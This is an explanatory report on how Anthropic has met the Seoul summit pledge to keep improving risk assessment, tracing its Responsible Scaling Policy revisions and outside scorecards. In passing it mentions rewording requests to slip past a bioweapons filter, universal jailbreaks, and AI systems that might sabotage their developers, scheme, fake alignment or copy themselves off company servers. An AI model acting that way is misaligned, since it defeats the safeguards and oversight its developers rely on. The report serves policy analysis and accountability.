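# Anthropic and Seoul Commitment V: the pledge to keep improving risk assessment and mitigation

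## What does Commitment V require?

Under Commitment V, a company promises to keep investing in its ability to carry out the first four Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those four cover assessing severe risks from advanced AI, setting limits on them, reducing them, and acting when a model goes over a limit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was one of sixteen companies that made the eight voluntary commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI developers that the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024.

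### The summit and the signatories

The Seoul meeting came six months after the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty.

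The document's only deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how it will find and manage severe risks from its models, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

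Anthropic had to do almost nothing new to meet the Seoul promise to publish a framework. It had released its first version in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and it released a second in October 2024. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces the Seoul promise to frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Publishing on time therefore proves little about Anthropic, and the promise to keep improving is more demanding.

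### Four terms

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) as a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" (version 3.4, 2026).

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company says it needs stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

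A mitigation is a measure that lowers a risk. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic's mitigations include classifiers (separate AI models that screen for dangerous requests and answers) and security controls that make it harder to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

An AI Safety Level, or ASL, is a numbered tier of such safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that each tier in the original RSP set out what Anthropic needed in place before its models reached the next level of capability, and that the company promised to pause if it fell short. Anthropic now uses the levels only for safeguards it already maintains. For future models, it prefers to describe the safety argument a developer should be able to make.

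### Commitments I to IV

AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), groups the first five commitments under one outcome, that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". Commitment V builds on the four before it.

- **I.** Companies assess the risks of a frontier model across its life, including before they deploy it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
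- **II.** They set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and they monitor how close a model is to crossing them.
- **III.** They explain how they will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within those thresholds.
- **IV.** They set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it at all.

Commitment V is about improving the work that other commitments already cover. A company can satisfy much of Commitment I by running a good set of tests before it releases a model. Commitment V concerns whether the company's tests, thresholds and safeguards improve from year to year.

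### The three duties in Commitment V

V contains three sentences, and each carries a duty.

Commitment V first requires companies to "continually invest in advancing their ability" to carry out the first four commitments. It names three areas for this work: finding and assessing risks, defining thresholds, and making mitigations more effective. Because the text introduces this list with "including", a company may also count work in other areas, but it can hardly ignore any of the named ones.

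The investment should also include "processes to assess and monitor the adequacy of mitigations", and to find additional ones as needed to keep risks below the thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI explain why these checks are needed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A safeguard may work less well in deployment than in testing. Attackers also find new methods, and developers build better tools around a model, so the danger can grow after launch even if the model doesn't change.

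Finally, companies will "contribute to and take into account" emerging best practice, international standards, and the science of identifying, assessing and mitigating AI risk. This requires them to publish their own methods and learn from others'. The word "emerging" matters because signatories separately affirm, in the document's opening, that they will implement *current* best practices such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

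Companies "will" invest and "will" share and learn, but they only "should" check. In technical standards, "should" normally marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. The Seoul text has no "shall" and does not explain how the signatories meant "will" and "should", but "will" reads as the firmer promise. The duty to check therefore has the weakest verb, even though it is the most concrete of the three and an outsider could verify it simply by asking for a test log. A company that skipped its checks could argue that it had ignored a suggestion, but the argument would be weak because companies *will* invest in the effectiveness of mitigations, and it is hard to see how a company improves the effectiveness of something it never measures.

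### What the text leaves out

Commitment V does not set a baseline for measuring improvement. For Anthropic, the baseline could be its policy of September 2023, its practice on the day it signed, or the framework it had in force at the February 2025 deadline. Under either of the first two, the October 2024 revision would be the first evidence of improvement, while under the third it would be part of the baseline. In the statement that the UK government published with the announcement, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, listed existing company priorities, such as red-teaming and work with outside experts, but did not specify a baseline.

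Commitment V sets no amount that companies must invest. Under Commitment VI, companies will assign "sufficient resources" to keeping the first five commitments, but the signatories fixed no budget, headcount or share of computing power. The word "continually" in Commitment V rules out a single burst of spending but sets no interval, so a company that improves its tests every month and one that does so every other year can both say they invest continually.

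V's most serious gap is probably that it includes no measure of improvement. The document ends with a note that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but no similar note applies to V. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety, but V gives the public no way to tell how much a company has improved. Other safety frameworks have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept them, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who grades such commitments as they stand will produce results highly open to interpretation. One remedy in that paper is to translate each commitment into controls, meaning specific actions that a reviewer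 can check. For V, a control might be "rerun the filter tests every three months and record the results", but the signatories wrote no controls.

Finally, nobody enforces the promise. Under Commitment VII, companies publish information on how they implement the other commitments and share more detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate", but no body is assigned to rule on what they report. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the first international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge in 2024 and said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the largest developers had weakened key voluntary commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that governments had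 not yet put a durable alternative in place.

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and carries fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fines apply to breaches of a company's own framework, not of the Seoul text, so a company that never improved a modest framework could comply with it while breaking Commitment V. Volunteers, chiefly a US watchdog called the Midas Project, judge whether companies keep the Seoul promises. The Midas Project released its Seoul Tracker in February 2025 and found that most signatories had missed some part of what they promised, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

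### The clause on changing approaches

The document's opening states that companies' approaches to meeting the outcomes "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing, and that companies will explain any changes and their reasons in public updates. Anna Makanju, then a vice president at OpenAI, singled out this willingness to refine approaches alongside the science as a strength of the commitments.

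The scope of the allowance is debatable because the sentence describes the approaches as those "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". On a narrow reading, a company may change how it carries out the eight promises, for instance by swapping one kind of test for another. On a broad reading, the eight paragraphs are themselves the approaches, and a company may depart from any of them, including V, if it publishes its reasons. The three outcomes stay fixed on both readings, so a company that invoked the clause would still have to identify, assess and manage risks effectively.

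The clause also fits awkwardly with V. Improving the definition of thresholds is part of the duty to invest, so a company that never revised its thresholds would fall short. Yet the duty to check is a duty to keep risks below *pre-defined* thresholds, and a company can make that easier by loosening them. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a better definition from a looser one. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks that had become weaker without clear justification, and they argue that outsiders need change logs with reasons to tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it. Anthropic keeps such a log for the RSP, which has gone through nine versions. Publishing a reason satisfies the clause even if the reason is poor, because the signatories set no standard for judging reasons.

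### Effort, output and result

Commitment V contains no measure of compliance, so anyone who grades a company on it has to choose what to count. They can count *effort*, meaning the money, staff and computing time the company puts in; *output*, such as research papers, new tests and policy revisions; or *results*, meaning the more accurate assessments and lower risk that the commitment is meant to produce.

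Commitment V can be read as a promise of effort or of results, because "invest" refers to effort and "advancing their ability" refers to a result. If a company spends heavily on a new method for detecting dangerous capabilities and the method fails, it has still invested, and it would be harsh to say that it broke its promise. After five years of only failures, that defence would be hard to accept, since the investment was meant to advance the company's ability.

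Output is by far the easiest to see from outside, because papers and policies are public by design. Companies can keep their safety budgets private, and Commitment VII lets them withhold sensitive commercial information where disclosure would do disproportionate harm. But there is good reason to be wary of output. Stelling and colleagues caution that what a company has documented may not reflect what it does, and a paper on a better test is no evidence that the company has run the test on its own models.

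Results matter most, but they are hard to interpret even with full access. Better assessment can raise the measured risk, because new tests find dangers that the old ones missed. Fewer successful attacks on a filter may mean that the filter is stronger or that the testers tried less hard. Anthropic's RSP provides for an outside review about once a year, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can establish that Anthropic followed its steps, but not whether they made anything safer.

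### A hypothetical case

Suppose a company adds a filter to its model to block requests for help with biological weapons. Before launch, its testers send the filter 1,000 such requests, and it stops 990. Over the following year the company publishes forty safety papers, several of them on better ways to test models for dangerous knowledge, but nobody reruns the filter test. During that year, people on a public forum find a way to reword requests so that the filter would stop only 700 of the 1,000.

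The company can fairly claim to have met the duty to invest, because its research on testing for dangerous knowledge is part of risk assessment, which V names. A strict grader would give partial credit, because V also names the effectiveness of mitigations, which the company neglected. The company has plainly contributed under the duty to share and learn, but it has failed to take into account what others learned, since the rewording trick was public and the company did nothing with it.

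The company has completely failed the duty to check. That would be true even if the filter still stopped 990 rather than 700, because the company had no process that could have detected a drop and would have been safe only by luck. The lapse also affects Commitment I, under which risk assessments should consider how well existing mitigations work. If the company's next assessment relies on the old figure of 99 percent, that assessment will be wrong too.

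Someone grading output would rank this company near the top of the industry, but someone who graded results and knew about the filter would rank it far lower. The forty papers would not help them find out about the filter. A company that retested its filter every month and published nothing would meet the duty to check but would not contribute to anyone else's knowledge.

Anthropic does retest its safeguards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system to attack them, then compared that system with the bug bounties (cash rewards for outsiders who find flaws) it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. This is the kind of checking V describes, though the account is Anthropic's own.

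## How did the Seoul Tracker judge the evidence Anthropic offered?

The Midas Project gave Anthropic a B- in February 2025, and no company in its Seoul Tracker did better. The grade covers Anthropic's handling of the Seoul commitments in general. The Midas Project's press release, its homepage and its director's announcement of the tracker contain no separate verdict on Commitment V. Anthropic's own evidence also concerns the commitments in general.

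### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic reports on its voluntary promises in a part of its website called the Transparency Hub. It describes its practices under a series of headings and lists the pledges related to each one. In the version of 23 July 2026, it relates five headings to the Seoul commitments:

- the RSP and the Frontier Compliance Framework, a document that Anthropic published in December 2025 and uses to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulation
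- how the company identifies risks
- its internal and external risk assessments
- how it shares information about risks
- its public reports on its models and policies

Anthropic relates each of these to the Seoul document as a whole and never cites Commitment V by number. The five links were the same in early 2025, before Anthropic wrote the compliance framework, and in August 2025, when it revised the text. The early 2025 version is still dated 19 November 2024 but describes an economic research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025, so the stated date is not a reliable guide to when the text changed.

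The links leave out some of the best evidence for V. Under "Post-Deployment Monitoring", Anthropic lists its bug bounties and describes how it updates its classifiers as it learns how people use its models. This is close to V's duty to check that mitigations still work, but Anthropic links it to other pledges, such as a G7 code of conduct. Anthropic also does not link its work on international technical standards to the Seoul safety commitments, although contributing to such standards is part of V.

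In the July 2026 version, Anthropic also reports that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak (a single trick that gets past the safeguard on a wide range of requests) against its newest filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. These filters also examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works. In early 2025 Anthropic had mentioned only "advanced classifiers". Resisting every universal attack so far would be real progress in mitigation. But Anthropic relates this work to pledges on child safety, elections and terrorism, and it doesn't report there how many people tried to break the filters or for how long.

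The labels are a smaller problem than the descriptions. Anthropic organised the hub by theme because its pledges overlap, and a company can keep a promise without citing its number. But in all three versions, Anthropic introduces its risk assessment methods with the words "we may employ the following techniques" and lists the same nine, from regular evaluations and red-teaming to outside certification. It does not show there which techniques it used on which model, or whether they work better than they did a year earlier.

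Some of the text changed. In early 2025 Anthropic had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research. By July 2026 its RSP thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, automated research in key fields such as AI, and misaligned AI systems (those whose goals differ from what their developers intended) in high-stakes settings. Radiological and nuclear threats now appear in the compliance framework, alongside cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This wider list of dangers is probably the hub's clearest sign of progress in identifying risks. By July 2026 the company had also begun publishing Risk Reports every three to six months.

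Other changes made the text less firm. Early in 2025 Anthropic wrote that a model with a threshold capability would present "intolerable levels of risk" under its existing safeguards, which echoes the Seoul text. By August it wrote only that the thresholds corresponded to different levels of required safeguards. That wording ties a threshold to an action but leaves out what the company would find unacceptable. In its passage on sharing information, Anthropic had said that it "launched an initiative" to fund outside evaluations. The passage now says only that it "may fund" them, though Anthropic still lists the initiative elsewhere.

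Commitment V is a promise to invest, but Anthropic gives no spending figure when it describes its risk assessment and mitigation. It does give figures for other work: $200 million for a partnership with the Gates Foundation, another $200 million for economic research, and an initial $150 million for a fellowship programme. So it has no general objection to publishing budgets. Publishing its safety spending each year would provide direct evidence of effort.

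### The Seoul Tracker

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's executive director, announced the tracker on the online forum LessWrong on 10 February 2025, the day the French summit officially opened and the companies' safety frameworks were due. The Midas Project is a small organisation that began in early 2024, and most participants in its campaigns are unpaid volunteers. On its homepage, it describes the tracker as an assessment of "five key components" but does not name them. The Seoul document's first outcome also has five commitments, so Commitment V may well be one of the components, but that is a guess.

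Johnston called the tracker "one opinionated take on the quality of the commitments as written" and, where there was evidence, as implemented, and said readers should not take the grades too seriously. Grading this way works better for V's pledge to improve thresholds, which a grader can read in a policy, than for its pledges on investment and checks.

In a press release of 19 February, republished by the Journal of Cyber Policy, the Midas Project reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral AI among the ten, but not Anthropic. Six companies received an F. If the six signatories not among the ten did fulfil every component, a company could do so and still get no more than a B-, which would mean the grades measured the quality of the policies as well as their existence.

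The Midas Project mainly criticized all the companies' risk thresholds as vague and incomplete. This is relevant to V because companies pledged in Commitment V to get better at defining thresholds. But the criticism describes the thresholds as of February 2025 and doesn't show whether Anthropic's had improved over the previous year. The Midas Project also credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with addressing specific dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

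Companies with very different grades on V could both get a B- overall. Suppose, for illustration, that the tracker averaged five equally weighted grades on the US academic scale. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3 and a C 2, and a plus or minus moves the grade by about 0.3. A company with four Bs and a C- on V would average 2.74, and one with three C+ grades, a B and an A on V would average 2.78. Both would get a B- overall, although the second company would be far better at what V requires.

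Commitment V is a promise to improve continually, and Anthropic had had less than nine months to keep it when it received a B- in February 2025. The company had revised its RSP once in that time. The grade doesn't cover Anthropic's later work, though Johnston planned to update the tracker as policies changed and later criticised some of Anthropic's new thresholds on the forum.

### Other scorecards

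Researchers have used 30 indicators to score companies on the voluntary commitments that the White House secured in 2023, which Anthropic lists among its own. A high score would be some evidence that a company keeps its commitments, but the White House commitments came before the Seoul text, so the score could not establish whether Anthropic had kept Commitment V.

Stelling and colleagues came closer to V's subject. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria and published their reasoning for every score. This lets readers see weaknesses in particular parts of a framework that a single letter grade would hide. They first released the study in December 2025, two months before Anthropic rewrote the RSP, so their original scores apply to an earlier version. Scoring the new RSP against the same criteria would be a good test of whether the policy had improved, though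 it would assess only the written policy.

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most useful of these scorecards for Commitment V because it has graded Anthropic repeatedly. Its reviewers grade companies in six domains, including risk assessment. The table shows Anthropic's grades in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, the *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, and the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

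| Anthropic's result | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Overall grade | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Risk assessment | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | A- | B- | B |
| Information sharing | A- | A- | B+ |

Anthropic's risk assessment received a C+ in July 2025, then a B, then a C+ again in July 2026. The B makes it doubtful that the company made no progress over the year. Either its risk assessment got better and then worse within those twelve months, or the grading changed.

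The other companies' grades suggest that Anthropic's fell at least partly because of how the reviewers graded. Between July and December 2025, risk assessment grades rose for six of the seven companies in both editions, and Meta's stayed the same. Over the next seven months, grades fell for six of the eight companies in both editions. OpenAI dropped from a B to a C+, as Anthropic did, and DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F. Most of the industry may have improved and then slipped at the same time, but a simpler explanation is that the reviewers became more generous and then stricter, or that they looked at different things.

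The Future of Life Institute used six indicators for risk assessment in both December 2025 and July 2026, but their content could have changed. It revised other parts of the index, expanding the domain on current harms from seven indicators to nine. The two C+ grades are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's performance stayed the same, and no evidence that it improved.

A reviewer's comment in the July 2025 edition is more informative than the letter grade. The leading companies had slightly improved their model cards (the reports they publish with new models), but the reviewer told the Future of Life Institute that the reasoning connecting a test to the relevant risk "is usually absent". A company could fix this specific weakness. If Anthropic now explained in each report why a test result makes a particular disaster more or less likely, that would be progress under Commitment V, whatever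 its grade.

Anthropic's grade for its safety frameworks rose in each edition, from a C to a C+ to a B-. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute criticised several developers, including Anthropic, for weakening their commitments. Both findings can be right, because a framework may cover more risks, or explain them better, while binding the company less.

### First place with a C+

Anthropic came first in the Seoul Tracker and in all three of these editions of the index. Axios reported the July 2026 result as a first place with "only a C+ overall". The scores measure companies against the grader's idea of good practice, so a company can come first with a mediocre score if its rivals do worse. The nine companies averaged 1.27 points in July 2026, roughly a D, which left Anthropic comfortably ahead. Johnston thought as poorly of the field in 2025, finding that compliance and quality were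 both much worse than hoped and that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

Ranks are also a poor guide to progress. Alibaba Cloud's score fell from 0.98 to 0.87 between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company rose from eighth place to sixth because other companies' scores fell further. Anthropic remained first, but its lead over OpenAI shrank from 0.54 points in July 2025 to 0.38 a year later, almost entirely because OpenAI's score rose.

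Overall letter grades can also mislead because a tiny change in score can change the grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026 when its score dropped by 0.03 points, from 2.31 to 2.28. Anthropic's 2.66 is close to 2.7, the value of a B- on the US scale, so a gain of 0.04 might have led to headlines about improvement.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade, a C+, for risk assessment, the domain closest to Commitment V.

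## Did Anthropic's policy revisions improve its risk assessment?

Anthropic has put eight versions of its RSP into force since it signed the Seoul commitments. Only the first, version 2.0, existed when the Seoul Tracker appeared. Across these versions, Anthropic has described most of the dangers it looks for more clearly and has promised to explain its conclusions in more detail. It has also dropped several promises about what it would test in advance and what it would do if a model proved too dangerous.

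The table draws on the change log that Anthropic keeps at the end of the policy.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a written case that a model is far from each threshold; added a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define tests one safety level ahead |
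| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the policy; introduced Risk Reports and the Roadmap; ended the unilateral pause commitment |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
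| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

Version 3.4 of the policy appears to be the latest. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Zinner reported that the newest entry on Anthropic's policy page in mid-November was the August Risk Report.

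### Fewer fixed tests

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic specified tests in advance. Version 2.0 instead required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers and trigger warnings too early. In principle this is an improvement, because a model no longer passes merely by scoring low on tests that may be out of date. But an outsider can check fairly easily whether a company ran a named test, while judging whether its argument was good enough is much harder.

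The same revision removed several numerical commitments. Anthropic had set aside 1 percent of computing power for elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability during testing. It had also promised a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic replaced these with a general duty to match the effort of a realistic attacker and to estimate informally how a model's abilities might grow. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six.

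Anthropic published an account of its own lapses at the same time. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic responded to the weak techniques by starting to track such gaps, and to the late tests and missing buffer by relaxing the requirements. Relaxing them may have been right, since Anthropic found that quarterly deadlines led to rushed work and that nobody could yet predict a reliable buffer. Still, fixing a test is stronger evidence of the improvement Commitment V calls for than relaxing a requirement that Anthropic had not met.

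Version 2.0 did more to improve how safeguards are checked. Anthropic introduced separate reports on what a model can do and on whether its safeguards are adequate, and it promised to seek internal criticism and outside expert input on both.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online critique of version 2.0, identified a gap in the dangers the policy covered. The 2023 policy had dealt with containment, including the risk that a model might copy itself off the company's computers. Version 2.0 dealt only with security and did not address models that scheme against their developers. Anthropic filled part of this gap in version 3.0 by adding a threshold for AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out disastrous sabotage.

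### The threshold for automating AI research

Anthropic worries that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace. It has redefined the threshold for this danger in four of the seven revisions since version 2.0.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to survive and spread without human help. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint based on software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its own preparations. It would not automatically strengthen safeguards, because it no longer thought that these abilities alone called for ASL-3 protection.

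Version 2.0 also contained a new threshold, which a model could cross either by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher or by dramatically accelerating AI progress. Anthropic said in October 2024 that crossing it could call for ASL-4 security or higher. In version 2.1 the company split the threshold in two. Automating entry-level research became AI R&D-4, which required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from misaligned models. Dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security. The split made the policy more precise, but it also meant that automating an entry-level researcher's work would require only ASL-3 security.

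By February 2026 Anthropic's models were close to the AI R&D-4 threshold. On 10 February the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". As a cautious response to that doubt, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. On 24 February, version 3.0 of its policy took effect without AI R&D-4. GovAI found that Anthropic had also dropped the duty to produce an affirmative case. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" at a single threshold, which resembles the old AI R&D-5.

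Version 3 also has no counterpart to the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint, an early threshold that was easier to measure and carried lighter duties than later ones. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds of this kind.

In version 3.0, a model crossed the remaining threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This could mean either that AI improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic explained in version 3.1 that it meant the pace of improvement, which does not necessarily double when researchers' productivity does.

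In Anthropic's example, a company in a normal year triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two normal years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled only if the company achieves that in one year. A 27-fold gain in a year, though three times the normal figure, would be only one and a half times the normal pace.

Version 3.4 uses a stricter comparison. Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI help and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Models also meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

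Because the threshold requires further acceleration, it excludes cases where AI tools only keep progress from slowing. If AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without these tools, they have doubled the pace by keeping it steady. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may well stay steady. That reason is coherent, but it means that a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without reaching the threshold.

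Anthropic's August Risk Report covers its models up to 15 July 2026, a week after version 3.4 took effect. In that report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. In the worked example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold, short of the required 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold.

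*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's own estimate as roughly a doubling, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. With uncertainty this wide, small changes to the wording of a threshold can decide whether a company has crossed it.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic kept redefining the threshold to stay below it. But eight days earlier, the company had added to the filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened, which suggests that, after four redefinitions, it still had no reliable way to tell when it was approaching the threshold.

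Anthropic's revision of a weapons threshold in version 3.3 is also hard to classify as stricter or looser. The old wording covered models that could significantly help an expert-backed team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers models that could replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. A model must therefore do more to cross the threshold, but the weapon can be less extreme. Anthropic said the new version matches the real threat better, and it may be right.

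### Two promises that Anthropic cut back in 2025

In a July 2025 article and again in a July 2026 newsletter, The Midas Project argued that Anthropic had weakened its policy. Two changes from spring 2025 support that argument.

Anthropic had promised that by the time it developed models at one safety level, it would have defined the tests for the next. The tests were meant to show the company what a dangerous ability looked like before it built a model that might have it. In the log for version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it had decided not to keep this promise. It explained that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, and it committed instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

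Anthropic is right that the tests should not be grouped by level, since a model's knowledge of biology need not rise in step with its skill at AI research. But the company could still have promised to define the tests for each threshold before any model came near it. A review at the moment of an upgrade may come too late for that, so the change weakened Anthropic's plans for risk assessment.

The other change narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic made it on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The policy had already excluded highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. The revision extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and to sophisticated insiders in general.

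Anthropic replied that the main danger at this level was that large numbers of people would get access to a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this, and it said that few employees would be able to steal a model. For AI R&D-4, it was worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which does not depend on theft. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because one thief could publish the stolen weights, and then anyone with enough computing power could run the model without its safeguards. The timing also makes it unclear whether Anthropic had changed its mind about the threat or had found that it could not meet the standard in time. In either case, narrowing a requirement does not make a safeguard more effective, so the change is not evidence of progress under Commitment V.

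Version 3.0 of the policy again addressed the risk from insiders. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It tied this plan to the threshold for automated research.

### What version 3.0 added

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic training make biological weapons, it will keep safeguards at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections, with filters no weaker than its first Constitutional Classifiers. This gives Anthropic a baseline, which Commitment V lacks. But a company could meet that baseline without improving its safeguards.

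The Risk Reports are the most important addition for Commitment V. In them, Anthropic must describe how its models might cause a catastrophe, give evidence about their abilities, discuss how well its safeguards work and estimate the remaining risk. It must also report notable departures from the practices in its previous report. A Risk Report that followed these rules would explain how tests relate to risks, an explanation the Future of Life Institute's reviewer had found missing in 2025. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which GovAI welcomed because a model can be dangerous before its public release.

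The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic may change the goals, but it says it will try not to lower them simply because it cannot reach them. GovAI suggested that the company could commit to minimum staffing or investment for them. Version 3.4 includes no such minimum, which would have given outsiders the measure of effort that Commitment V lacks.

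GovAI's main worry about the new documents was that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", since the company sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.2 partly addressed this by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an outside review. Version 3.4 weakened internal scrutiny, as Anthropic must now show the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

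Unless the trust requests one, Anthropic has to obtain a full outside review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. The November declaration has made this condition harder to apply. Anthropic said that it had met the threshold a day after saying, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met it. If the company has crossed the threshold but no particular model has, Anthropic could argue that no review is due.

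### The end of the pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would stop on its own if it had to, but Version 3.0 contains no such promise.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

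GovAI reacted badly at first, mainly because it thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Its view improved partly because Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was weaker than it looked. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from version 2.0 it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and it preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But it also thought that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and that some had lost trust in its other commitments as a result.

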